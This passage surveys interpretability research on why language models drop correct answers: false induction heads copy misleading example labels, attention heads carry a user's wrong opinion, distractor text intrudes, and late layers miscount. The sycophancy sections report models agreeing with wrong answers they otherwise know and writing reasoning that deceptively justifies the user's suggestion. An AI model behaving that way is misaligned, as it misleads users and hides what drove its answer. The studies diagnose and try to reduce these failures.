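Many language models contain induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Ms Okafor" and the model has just read "Ms" again, an induction head looks back to the earlier "Ms" and copies the word that followed it. Halawi and colleagues suspected that some late heads do the same at the level of categories: they look back to examples of the same kind as the new case and copy the labels. When those labels are false, the researchers call them false induction heads. Such a head has to be:

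- label-attending, which means that it concentrates its attention on the labels of the earlier examples;
- class-sensitive, which means that it prefers labels that follow inputs of the same class as the new one;
- label-promoting, which means that it raises the score of the labels it attends to.

The prefix-matching score measures the first two properties together:

PM = Σ_same a_i − (1 / (K − 1)) · Σ_other a_i

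Here a_i is the share of its attention that the head puts on the label of example i while the model processes the new case, and K is the number of possible labels. The first sum covers examples of the same class as the new case, and the second covers all others. Suppose the task is to sort words into plants, sports and animals, and the new word is "beet". A head that puts 60% of its attention on the labels of the plant examples and 20% on the other labels scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that puts 30% on the labels of each class's examples scores 0.3 − 0.6/2 = 0.

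Halawi and colleagues computed the score on a toy task of this kind and found that it was low in early layers and rose around the critical layer. To test the third property, they took the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and applied the output step to each head's output alone. On average, these heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the true label's. For random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04.

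Removing the five heads reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with true and false examples by an average of 38.9% across the 14 datasets, and lowered accuracy with true examples by 1.3 points. Removing five random heads had little effect. The researchers had picked the heads using only the toy task, so the result is good evidence that the same heads copy labels in many tasks.

It also leaves more than half of the gap unexplained. Halawi and colleagues suggest they may have missed some of the responsible components. Setting a head's output to zero may also give later layers inputs unlike those in training, which can lower accuracy by itself. Replacing the output with its average would be a less disruptive test.

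Models also overthink somewhat when the examples are true. Halawi and colleagues report that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on a majority of datasets, and they suggest the cause is a mismatch between predicting ordinary text and classifying it. The average effect is slight, since removing the late layers with true examples changed the accuracies in the table by between −1.5 and +0.5 points.

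They also acknowledge that prompts with dozens of false examples are unusual, but argue that they are worth studying because people's mistakes are often systematic. For example, an inexperienced programmer might use the wrong name for a function throughout a file, and a model that completes the code could then repeat the error.

### When every example has the same label

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested a more extreme prompt. It contains eight short descriptions, all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog ("barks, fetches sticks") that the model must label. Six open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters scored 12% or less, and four of them scored zero. With a balanced mix of labels, the same models scored between 51 and 86%. Accuracy also collapsed when the task was to label sentiment, temperature or size, and when there were four possible labels instead of two.

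Liu applied the logit lens to the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B. With misleading labels in the prompt, the lens favoured "dog" over "cat" in nearly 100% of cases at layers 9 to 11 but in 0% by layer 14, which looks like an override. With balanced labels, the figure also started near 100% and fell to 49%, so about half of the drop occurred without misleading labels. Liu scored only descriptions of dogs, so a lens that favoured "dog" at layers 9 to 11 regardless of the input would also have given readings near 100%.

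Activation patching gives firmer evidence about where the labels take effect. In Pythia-1B, Liu copied the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 at the last position from a run with balanced labels into a run with identical labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 4.8% to 43.1%, close to the 44.3% in the balanced run. Averaged over the test items, patching these layers recovered 98.4% of the gap between the two runs, while patching a typical set of three layers recovered only 18%. In Llama-3.2-1B, patching the five most influential layers recovered 89%.

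These figures show that the labels act through attention in a few layers. They do not show that the misled run contained the right answer, because the patched outputs came from a run that had seen different labels. Closing the whole gap would also only match the performance of the balanced run, and on this task Pythia-1B labelled only 56% of dogs correctly with balanced labels.

In Pythia-1B, patching just four heads recovered 87.6% of the gap, but removing them did not stop the model from failing and also lowered its accuracy with balanced labels. Other heads apparently have the same effect. In GPT-J, by contrast, removing five heads made a clear difference.

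Liu departs from the earlier account mainly on the evidence of prompts with nonsense labels. When the eight examples were labelled with a mixture of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", four models gave these five words between 42% and 67% of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that false induction heads cannot explain this, because there is no single label to copy. In Liu's account, the model treats the labels in the examples as the complete list of permitted answers.

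The two accounts may be more alike than this suggests. An attention head outputs a weighted average of what it reads, so a head that spreads its attention over five different labels can raise all five at once. Still, the result shows that copying need not depend on matching the class of the new case. The last label also matters. One correctly labelled example directly before the question raised accuracy from 0 to 100%, but the same example at the start of the prompt had no effect.

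### Is following the examples a mistake?

So far "correct" has meant correct by the ordinary meaning of the labels. But if every business story in a prompt is labeled "Sports", the prompt can also be read as defining a new task in which "Sports" is the right label for business stories. On that reading, the later layers replace a wrong intermediate answer with the right one.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues reversed all the labels in the examples of two-label tasks but marked the answers by the original labels, so a model that learned the reversed rule perfectly would score 0%. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, and hardly changed in small models. They describe following the reversed labels as an ability that appears with scale. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language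 models* (2023) likewise presents it as an improvement that models trained on arbitrary labels follow reversed ones more readily.

A study of arithmetic makes the objection concrete. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". The answer that fits the examples is 7. With 16 examples, Gemma-2 9B, an open Google model, gave such answers 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues traced this to three groups of attention heads:

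1. At each answer in the examples, some heads register that the number differs from the ordinary sum, which the model has already drafted in its early layers.
2. At the final equals sign, a group of later heads retrieves this discrepancy and adds one to the new sum.
3. Heads in the last two layers combine the results into the output.

When the researchers replaced the outputs of six heads in the second group with those from a run on ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary sum in 100% of cases. Each head contributes part of the shift. For example, one raises the score of the next number up, while another lowers the score of the original sum. Ye and colleagues found the same kinds of heads in Llama-2, Llama-3 and, less clearly, Mistral.

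When the examples in a prompt have false labels, the network computes the ordinary answer first, and late attention heads then change it to fit the examples. Ye and colleagues describe both addition and classification with false examples as a two-step task, z = f(g(x)), where g is the ordinary addition or classification and f is the change that the examples demonstrate. They warn that removing these heads to make a model more truthful could damage useful abilities. In Gemma-2, the same six heads also helped with simple ciphers and with addition in base 8.

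In one experiment, Halawi and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so the examples taught no alternative rule for the model to follow. GPT-J's accuracy was still 15 points lower than with true labels, and earlier layers again did better than the last one. These results are harder to explain as the model following its examples, although a model that follows randomly labeled examples might treat the label as unrelated to the text.

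Halawi and colleagues also replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". If the model only learned which label goes with which class, the readings should have looked the same with either pair. Accuracy fell in the late layers in both cases, but stopping early beat chance only with the meaningful words. They conclude that the truth of the labels matters. But the result also fits the objection, because only the examples make "A" the right label for a good review, so there was no usual meaning for the middle layers to use. The experiment indicates where the middle layers' advantage comes from, but not which standard the final answer should meet, since that depends on what the user wanted.

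### Newer models

Recent models still respond to false labels, though often only partly. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight examples from SST-2. The model classified 92.5% of the reviews correctly with true labels and 47.4% with reversed labels. With reversed labels, about half of its answers followed the examples and the rest followed the ordinary meaning of the words.

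Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured these two influences inside the Qwen3 models and found heads much like false induction heads. In the middle layers, some heads write the class of each example into the position of its label. In the upper layers, others compare the class of the new sentence with these records and copy the matching labels. Gao and Gao gave each model the same prompts twice, once with the usual label words and once with the two words exchanged. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the label that fits the examples minus that of the other label, and split it into two parts:

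margin with usual labels = R + P

margin with exchanged labels = R − P

R is the part that follows the examples, and P is the part that follows the meaning of the words.

| Model size (parameters) | R | P | Margin with exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |

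In the smallest model, the two influences cancel out. In the largest, the examples have the stronger influence, and a margin of 1.05 makes the label they support almost three times as probable as the other. This matches what Wei and colleagues found by studying models' outputs. Training the 4-billion-parameter model to follow instructions made both influences about two and a half times larger and barely changed their ratio.

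Gao and Gao's study supports the copying mechanism, but they did not trace accuracy from layer to layer, so it does not test whether accuracy rises and then falls. They found that word meaning also begins to influence the output in the late layers, where it competes with the copied labels. This complicates the idea that late layers replace a finished answer. The copying is spread over about 90 attention heads in the 4-billion-parameter model, none of which is necessary on its own.

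*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) identifies attention heads whose support for the correct rule drops when just one example in the prompt is wrong.

*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on prompts where it is clearer what the user wanted. The 3,500 prompts use several consistent examples to teach a false rule, for instance in physics or history. The wording indicates that the rule is someone's personal theory or otherwise does not apply, and the question asks for the real answer, so following the examples is an error. Of the answers that matched either the facts or the false rule, 55% were factual for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 14% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Size did not help in the Qwen3 base models, where the factual share was 28% at 0.6 billion parameters and 24% at 14 billion. Deleting the examples raised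 the factual share by 30 points on average, while deleting only the statement of the false rule raised it by 8.

Li and colleagues also searched the MLPs in the last 12 layers of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for units that favoured the false answer and became more active when the examples were present. The strongest candidates were in the last three layers. Resetting 50 of these units to their values from a prompt without examples shifted the margin towards the true answer by only 0.07, though resetting random units had almost no effect. In GPT-J, removing the late MLPs made little difference. The two findings are compatible if attention brings in the false pattern and the MLPs after it slightly strengthen its effect.

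## Can a user's opinion or irrelevant text displace a correct answer?

Language models can also go wrong without seeing any false examples. If a user states a wrong answer along with a question, many models agree, even when they answer the same question correctly on its own. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Models also make more mistakes when a prompt contains irrelevant text that doesn't suggest any answer. In both cases, the model can produce the correct answer in a separate run without the added text. In an override, the correct answer loses its lead within a single run, so these effects alone don't show that an override occurred.

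### What changes when a user states a wrong answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven open models of roughly 7 billion parameters on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before each question, always naming one of the three wrong options. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1%. These figures include questions that the models would have missed anyway, so they overstate how often the opinion displaced a correct answer. Agreement was similar whether users presented themselves as beginners or experts. It was 13.6% higher on average when users gave the opinion as their own ("I believe") than when the prompt attributed it to someone else ("they believe").

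To follow the choice through the layers, the researchers applied the logit lens to the four answer letters and rescaled the result:

score(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

The leading option always scores 1 and the last one 0. Logits of 5, 4, 3 and 1 give scores of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, but so do logits of 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01. We therefore can't tell from a high score whether the lead is large.

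In the first ten of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 32 layers, the correct option and the user's option had similar scores whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. The scores diverged at layers 16 to 19, where the correct option moved ahead if there was no opinion and the user's option moved ahead if there was one. Wang and colleagues report that the correct answer never gained a strong lead when the opinion was present. In their account, the opinion keeps a preference for the correct answer from forming, so this is not an override in the strict sense, despite their paper's title. However, their curves are averages and could hide a minority of questions on which the correct answer did lead for a few layers.

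They also copied internal states between the two runs at layer 32, where they found the largest difference (elsewhere they put the peak around layer 23). Copying a state from the plain run into the opinion run reduced agreement by 36%, and copying one from the opinion run into the plain run raised agreement to 47%. Layer 32 is the last layer, so the copied state already contains the model's answer, and the experiment cannot show which layers made the difference.

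### Attention heads that carry the opinion

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, located the change more precisely in the same Llama model. They used only science and medicine questions that the model reliably answered correctly, even with the options' letters or texts swapped. On 32.8% of these questions, at least one of the three possible wrong opinions changed the answer. The experiments below use only those questions, each with the opinion that had the strongest effect.

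On these questions, the lens gave each of the four options about 25%, the chance level, up to layer 16. From layer 17 on, the correct option rose in the plain run and the user's option rose in the opinion run. The correct answer had no clear lead for the user's opinion to displace, since it was at only 23% at layer 16 even in the plain run.

The opinion arrives before layer 17, in a form that the lens doesn't show. Chen and colleagues copied the state at the last position from the plain run into the opinion run, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the original preference returned:

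recovery = (D_patched − D_opinion) / (D_plain − D_opinion)

D is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the user's answer. A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the preference of the plain run. Recovery began to rise around layer 12. In a comparison prompt that contained no opinion but moved the correct answer to another letter, patching had almost no effect before layer 17. So something specific to the opinion enters between layers 12 and 16, and the model selects its answer afterwards.

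Patching individual attention heads revealed two groups: "opinion heads" in the earlier layers, which matter only when the prompt contains an opinion, and "answer retrieval heads" from layer 17 on, which matter in both comparisons. A probe on the retrieval heads' outputs can read the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the opinion run.

Chen and colleagues selected only questions on which the model gave sycophantic answers. When they replaced the outputs of four opinion heads with those from the plain run, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 100% to 13.5%. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the effect is spread across more heads. Without the opinion signal, the later heads mostly retrieve the correct answer as usual. The model had therefore kept the ability to retrieve the answer, which is different from having retrieved it and then lost it.

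The opinion heads do more than copy a word. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". None of the ten qualified as an induction head, so they probably work differently from the false induction heads that copy wrong labels. Their output seems to point to an option in the prompt. When the researchers moved this output into an unrelated question, it promoted the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as a retrieval head's output did.

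The model does have a correct answer beforehand when it has already given one and the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" without proposing another. After this reply, Llama changed its answer on 38.6% of the questions it knew, Mistral on 10.7% and Gemma on 0.8%. Only four of the ten most influential early heads in Llama were the same as when the user stated an opinion. Several of the others encode the model's original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. But that answer comes from the text of the conversation, and the heads act before the layers in which the model retrieves its new answer. This, too, differs from late layers reversing an answer that can be read from a middle layer.

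### A peak in two smaller models and none in a large one

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that models register the user's error. The prompts had the form "I believe the answer to [question] is [answer]. Am I correct?" Pandey identified the attention heads whose output changed most when the opinion was wrong, and separately those whose output changed most when the model had to judge a false statement. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40% to 87% of the top heads were the same for both tasks.

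In Gemma-2-2B, setting these shared heads to zero raised agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false questions only went from 69% to 70%. The heads seem to carry a warning that helps the model resist wrong opinions. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points, so their role differs between models. Qwen3-8B's true-or-false accuracy was at chance level, 50%, both before and after.

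Pandey then read every layer of three models with the logit lens to see whether they detect the error first and agree later. The measure is the log-odds of rejecting the user's wrong opinion, compared between two groups of trials:

gap = average log-odds in trials where the model finally disagrees − average log-odds in trials where it finally agrees

| Model | Number of layers | Largest gap | Layer with largest gap | Gap at the last layer |
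|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 20.12 | 19 | 8.87 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 6.60 | 30 | 3.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 1.86 | 80 | 1.86 |

In the two smaller models, the gap peaks before the last layer, at 127% and 89% above its final value. Pandey interprets this as detection followed by an override. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap is largest at the last layer, so there is no sign of a separate override. Pandey suggests that larger models spread the process over many layers. Replacing 57 of this model's heads with their average output changed agreement by only 3.5 points, which was within the margin of error.

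The measure does not show which reply ranked first in the trials that ended in agreement. Suppose the average log-odds fall from 15 to 5 in the trials where the model disagrees and rise from −5 to −4 where it agrees. The gap shrinks from 20 to 9, even though the model leaned towards agreeing all along in the trials where it agreed. If the model had favoured the correct reply equally in both groups and abandoned it late in one, the gap would be small in the middle and largest at the end. The peaks in Gemma and Mistral therefore don't establish overrides, and the missing peak in Llama doesn't rule them out. The comparison does show that the pattern in the smaller models is absent from the only large model Pandey measured this way.

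### False agreement among other models

In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), Kumarappan and Mujoo replaced the user's opinion with arguments from three other language models. All three argued for the same wrong option, and the prompt ended by stating that they agreed. The test used 400 humanities questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had answered correctly with more than 80% probability. The model switched to the wrong option on 75.75% of them, compared with 44% when a user simply insisted on the wrong answer.

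Without the models' names and the closing statement of agreement, the same arguments changed 35.75% of the answers. Restoring only the statement of agreement raised this to 81%. When one of the three models argued for the correct answer instead, the rate fell to 5.25%.

According to the lens, the wrong answer was ahead from layer 17. Kumarappan and Mujoo then patched the misled run by copying in the state from a run without the false claims. Patching at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, presumably because later attention heads could still attend to the claims. The effect grew from layer 14 on, and patching at layer 18 or later restored about 97% of the lost probability of the correct answer. Within layers 14 to 18, the attention outputs had an effect, but the MLP outputs had no measurable one.

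The layers after 18 left the patched state almost unchanged, even though the false claims were still in the prompt. A strong late override would have turned it back into the wrong answer. Together with the results of Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, this places the effect in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, around the layers where an answer first forms.

In another experiment, the researchers computed the average difference between misled and normal states at layer 25 and subtracted a multiple of it from the misled states. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 32.5 points, but the probability of the correct answer rose by only 10.5, and the other wrong options gained the rest. If the misled states had still contained the correct answer intact, it should have gained most of the probability. However, the intervention is crude and may have damaged other information.

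Kumarappan and Mujoo also tested the common explanation that models learn sycophancy from training on people's ratings of their answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). They compared base models, trained only to predict text, with their instruction-tuned versions, across four model families and three kinds of pressure. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, the base model changed its answer under pressure at least as often as the tuned model in 10 of 12 comparisons. When the false claims appeared as the model's own earlier messages, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer on 92.0% of questions and the tuned version on 37.9%.

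The effect therefore does not require post-training, the training that follows text prediction, but post-training can strengthen or weaken it. Chen and colleagues found that seven of the ten main opinion heads were already among the top ten in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The ten strongest heads in the tuned version had, on average, more than twice the effect they had in the base version. Pandey found a decrease when comparing two Llama models with 70 billion parameters and the same base weights. The older model agreed with wrong opinions in 39% of cases, and the newer one, which had updated post-training, did so in 3.5%.

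### Does written reasoning reduce the effect or mask it?

In the studies so far, the models had to answer immediately. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' immediate answers with those they gave after writing out their reasoning. A wrong suggestion came either from the user or from "a Stanford professor". For questions that the models answered correctly without any suggestion, the table gives the percentage on which they adopted the suggested wrong answer.

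| Model | User, immediate answer | User, with reasoning | Professor, immediate answer | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 25.1 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 | 1.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 | 23.9 | 77.3 | 44.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9 | 14.5 | 50.4 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 | 25.1 | 50.7 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3 | 8.2 | 83.9 | 20.7 |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, often a great deal, but made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more likely to abandon a correct answer. The professor was usually more persuasive than the user. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that expertise hardly matters, but they had mostly varied what users claimed about themselves. In Llama-3.1-8B, which both teams tested, the professor made no difference to immediate answers.

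When a model still gave in to a suggested answer after reasoning about a question with a known answer, its written reasoning most often supported another answer, or none, and then abruptly concluded with the suggested one. Less often, the reasoning contained calculation errors or invented facts that led to the suggestion. Feng and colleagues describe such texts as masking sycophancy with deceptive justifications. Models also make these mistakes when nobody has suggested an answer, so the text alone does not show that the suggestion caused them. When reasoning corrected a sycophantic answer, the text usually didn't mention the suggestion. A reader can therefore easily miss the suggestion's influence, whether the model gave in or corrected itself.

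The researchers also trained a tuned lens for each of the three open models and used these lenses to compare the original answer with the suggested one. At the first output token, the readings showed no clear preference in early layers and a strong one only from the middle layers on, as in the multiple-choice studies. They then took readings at ten points in the reasoning. In cases where only the written reasoning led to sycophancy, the preference was for the original answer at first and moved towards the suggested one as the text grew. This shift happened over many tokens, each requiring a complete pass through the network, so later layers need not reverse earlier ones in any single pass.

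### How irrelevant text weakens the right answer

An unrelated sentence can lower the logit of the correct answer even though it suggests no other answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "Computers are useful. The capital of Germany is". The first sentence lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer one about computers performing mathematical simulations lowered it by 2.3.

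A drop in the correct word's logit matters only if the logits of competing words do not fall with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a short unrelated statement reduced the correct word's logit by 1.45 on average but its lead over the strongest competitor by only 0.28. A paragraph of about 100 tokens reduced the lead by 1.20. In Qwen2.5-7B, the short statement increased the lead slightly. One unrelated sentence may therefore do little harm, while a longer passage tends to do more.

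Kukreja and colleagues traced how the irrelevant words reach the last position, where the model predicts the answer:

1. MLPs add associated information at the position of each word, so the state at "Germany" comes to contain facts about Germany and the state at "Computers" contains ideas related to computers. The irrelevant sentence leaves the associations at "Germany" practically unchanged.
2. Some attention heads copy content from the irrelevant words to the last position. The researchers call this parroting. Unlike induction, it does not depend on a repeated sequence. When the researchers exchanged the content at one word and held a head's attention fixed, its output shifted towards the new word.
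3. Other heads, which the researchers call intrusion heads, divert part of their attention to the irrelevant text and contribute less to the correct answer.

The copying heads output some of a word's associations along with the word itself, but these associations seem to do little damage. Removing the associations' main directions from the heads' output in Llama-3.1-8B changed the correct answer's logit only from 18.921 to 18.909. The model also doesn't appear to treat computers as a possible capital. The middle-layer heads that search the context for an answer gave unrelated text about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for a correct answer stated in a relevant sentence.

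To find out how the intrusion heads weaken "Berlin", the researchers split the output of each head into two parts:

head output = P + U

P comes from the irrelevant text and U from everything else, mainly the question. P promoted words related to the distractor but had almost no direct effect on the correct answer's logit. Most of the loss came from a weaker U. This makes sense because a head's attention weights always add up to 1, so a head that gives 40% of its attention to the irrelevant text has only 60% left for the rest of the prompt.

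Blocking the head's access to the irrelevant text removes P and redistributes its attention. If a is the share that the irrelevant text received, then, with the inputs to the head unchanged:

new output = U / (1 − a)

When a is 40%, U becomes 67% stronger. Kukreja and colleagues applied this method to about ten heads in each of four models, roughly 1% of the total. Across four benchmarks of mathematical, medical and general questions, it recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. In separate tests, it largely preserved the benefit of helpful context. Blocking twenty heads recovered only 30.5%, because some of them also read useful evidence. The method requires someone to specify which part of the prompt is context.

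Replacing the entire state at the last position with the one from a run without distractors recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy. Like Liu's patching experiments, this shows where the damage is, but it doesn't show that the distracted run had ever reached the correct answer.

The weaker contribution from the question suggests that the model builds less support for "Berlin" in the first place. These measurements compare prompts with and without distractors and do not establish whether "Berlin" ranked first at a middle layer of the distracted run. It may have on some questions, because the intrusion heads are concentrated in the late layers, and "Berlin" could have lost an earlier lead there.

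## Why do models miscount when their middle layers hold the right count?

Language models make mistakes on simple counting questions even when nothing in the prompt suggests a wrong answer. When asked how often a letter occurs in a word or how many words are in a list, many open models often give the same few numbers. Several recent studies report that the right count is still present inside the model, and some conclude that a learned bias toward certain numbers overrides it in the late layers.

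The best-known counting question is how many Rs there are in "strawberry". According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the leading models of November 2025 answered it correctly, but slight changes to the question, such as misspelling "strawberry", could still cause errors. The studies of what happens inside models use open models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters.

### Letters in a word

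Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. They tested Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so random guessing would score 33%. The base models scored close to that. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" almost every time, while the Llama models gave each of the three answers about equally often. Versions trained to follow instructions scored around 40%, and most of them alternated between "1" and "2".

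To find out whether the models had the count anyway, the researchers trained a linear probe for each letter at each layer and tested it on unseen words. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80% accurate in most layers. However, a model predicts its answer at the last token of the whole prompt. The researchers also trained probes there for Qwen2.5-3B, and these were less than 80% accurate at every layer. Some of the information about the count apparently doesn't reach the last token of the prompt.

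Datta and colleagues then applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly. At each point in the network, they measured the probability gap:

gap = P(the model's final answer) − P(the right count)

In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last layer's MLP widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention heads by 9, and the last layer's MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last layer's MLP widened it by about 7.5 points, and the other late components had almost no effect. Datta and colleagues conclude that the components that widened the gap suppress the correct answer.

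The gap can also widen without any suppression. Suppose the right count is 2, and the lens gives "1" a probability of 2% and "2" a probability of 1%. If the last layers raise these to 50% and 20%, the gap grows from 1 percentage point to 30, even though "2" was never ahead and has become 20 times more probable. Some widening was also likely because the researchers had selected prompts on which the model's final answer is wrong. A component that pushes Qwen towards "1" would help on prompts where the right count is 1.

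Activation patching adds some evidence. The researchers took pairs of prompts with different counts, such as the number of As in "apple" and in "ada", and copied the output of one component at a time from the first run into the second. This should normally move the second run's answer towards the first's, if it has any effect. One attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B consistently moved it the other way, by 10 to 15% of the difference between the two runs.

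A probe can extract the letter count, more reliably at the word itself than at the end of the prompt. Datta and colleagues do not report how often the right count was the top reading at a middle layer. They also did not test whether removing the suspected components would make the models count better. The models' accuracy was near chance, so they probably had no finished answer for later layers to overwrite.

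### Repeated words

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked models how many times "apple" appears in a list that consists of the word "apple" ten times. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. The larger Qwen2.5 models (3B and 7B) answered correctly.

The errors seem to come from a default answer that depends on the list's format. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 for every list length Venkatesh tested from 8 to 15, but it correctly counted ten items when the list repeated the digit 1 or 0 instead of a word. Llama-3.2-3B also gave the right answer when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words.

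Probes recovered the count from Llama-3.2-1B with an R² above 0.99 at every layer after the initial embedding. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average. But Venkatesh used only 13 prompts, one for each list length from 3 to 15. Longer lists make longer prompts, so a probe that picked up prompt length instead of the count would have done equally well.

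The lens readings are the main evidence for an override. Venkatesh looked only at the numbers from 1 to 19 and noted which one scored highest. In Llama-3.2-1B, the top number was 12 both before layer 14 and after that layer's attention step. The layer's MLP then changed it to 8, which became the answer. Venkatesh describes this as an MLP overwriting a correctly encoded count.

The correct count, however, was 10, so the layer-14 MLP replaced one wrong number with another. From layer 14 on, 10 was among the five highest readings but did not rank first. The top reading before the MLP was 12 for every tested list of 8 to 15 words. For a list of twelve words, the MLP does replace a correct top reading with a wrong one, but that reading was correct only by coincidence.

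When Llama-3.2-3B counted a list of ten words, the correct answer, 10, was the top-ranked number at layers 24 and 25, but the MLP of layer 26 changed the top number to 14. This is an override by the definition used here. However, the top number before layer 26 was also 10 for lists of 11 and 12 words, so that 10 was at best a rough estimate.

Venkatesh then disabled the layer-14 MLP in the smaller model by setting its output to zero. In the larger model, Venkatesh disabled the layer-26 MLP by either setting its output to zero or replacing that output with its average on lists of ten different words. The table shows the resulting answers.

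| Words in the list | 1B, unchanged | 1B, MLP zeroed | 3B, MLP zeroed | 3B, MLP averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, disabling the MLP corrected none of the wrong answers and made the one correct answer in the table wrong. In Llama-3.2-3B, using the average gave the right count for 8, 9 and 11 words and was off by one for 10 and 12. The layer-26 MLP therefore contributes to the wrong answer 14. But on the ten-word list, where the lens had shown 10 just before this MLP, neither method restored 10. The average itself may also have influenced the results, since it comes from a kind of list for which this model answers 11.

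Rewording the question changed the outcome as well. When Venkatesh asked Llama-3.2-3B "How many times does the word 'apple' appear", the reading before layer 26 was again 10, and this time the model answered 10. When the prompt used the wording "tally the occurrences", the reading was 8 both before and after layer 26, but the final answer was 10, a late rescue. These are single prompts, so they can't show which outcome is more common.

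Venkatesh reports no such ablation for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The lens also could not have shown the right answer, "10", in that model, because Qwen splits it into two tokens and the readings covered only single digits.

### Does the count disappear, or does it never reach the output?

In many of these models, probes can still read the count at the end of the network, where it should be harder to find if later layers had overwritten it. In Llama-3.2-3B, Venkatesh's probe had an R² of 0.93 at the final layer. This suggests that the count survives but the network never turns it into a high enough score for the right number.

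Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, argues for this explanation. The prompts contained a short passage and a question such as "How many cats are in the passage?". Garcia varied passage length independently of the count, so a probe could not succeed by measuring length alone. In Qwen3-8B, probes still recovered the count with an R² above 0.99. The logit lens at the last position was right on 41.6% of prompts at its best layer, layer 26, and on 38.6% at the final layer. This net drop is only 3 points, but late layers could have overridden more correct answers than that if they also corrected some wrong ones.

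Garcia's explanation concerns the output matrix W_U. It has one row for each token, and the score of a digit k is the product of its row, e_k, with the state. Suppose the state moves by a distance t in the direction w that encodes the count. Leaving out the rescaling step, the score of the digit then changes by:

change in score = t · |e_k| · cos(angle between w and e_k)

If the two directions are perpendicular, the cosine is 0 and the score doesn't change. In Qwen3-8B, the average cosine between the count direction and the number rows was at most 0.032 in absolute value at any layer. The average across layers was 0.016, about the same as for random directions. For comparison, a probe for the model's predicted next token had a cosine of 0.115.

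On a separate set of prompts with counts from 1 to 9, Garcia retrained only the nine digit rows of W_U. When the model could choose only among digits, its accuracy rose from 13.7% to 60.7%. Since the layers were unchanged, the final state must already have contained usable information about the count. But the repaired model never answered correctly when it could generate any text, so Garcia presents the repair as a diagnosis rather than a solution.

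*RepProbe* (2026) reports a similar result for models that count repeated actions in videos. A linear probe gives much better counts than the model's own answers, even though it uses the same state as the output step. When the models had to choose among number words, Qwen3-VL settled on "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2 on "eighteen".

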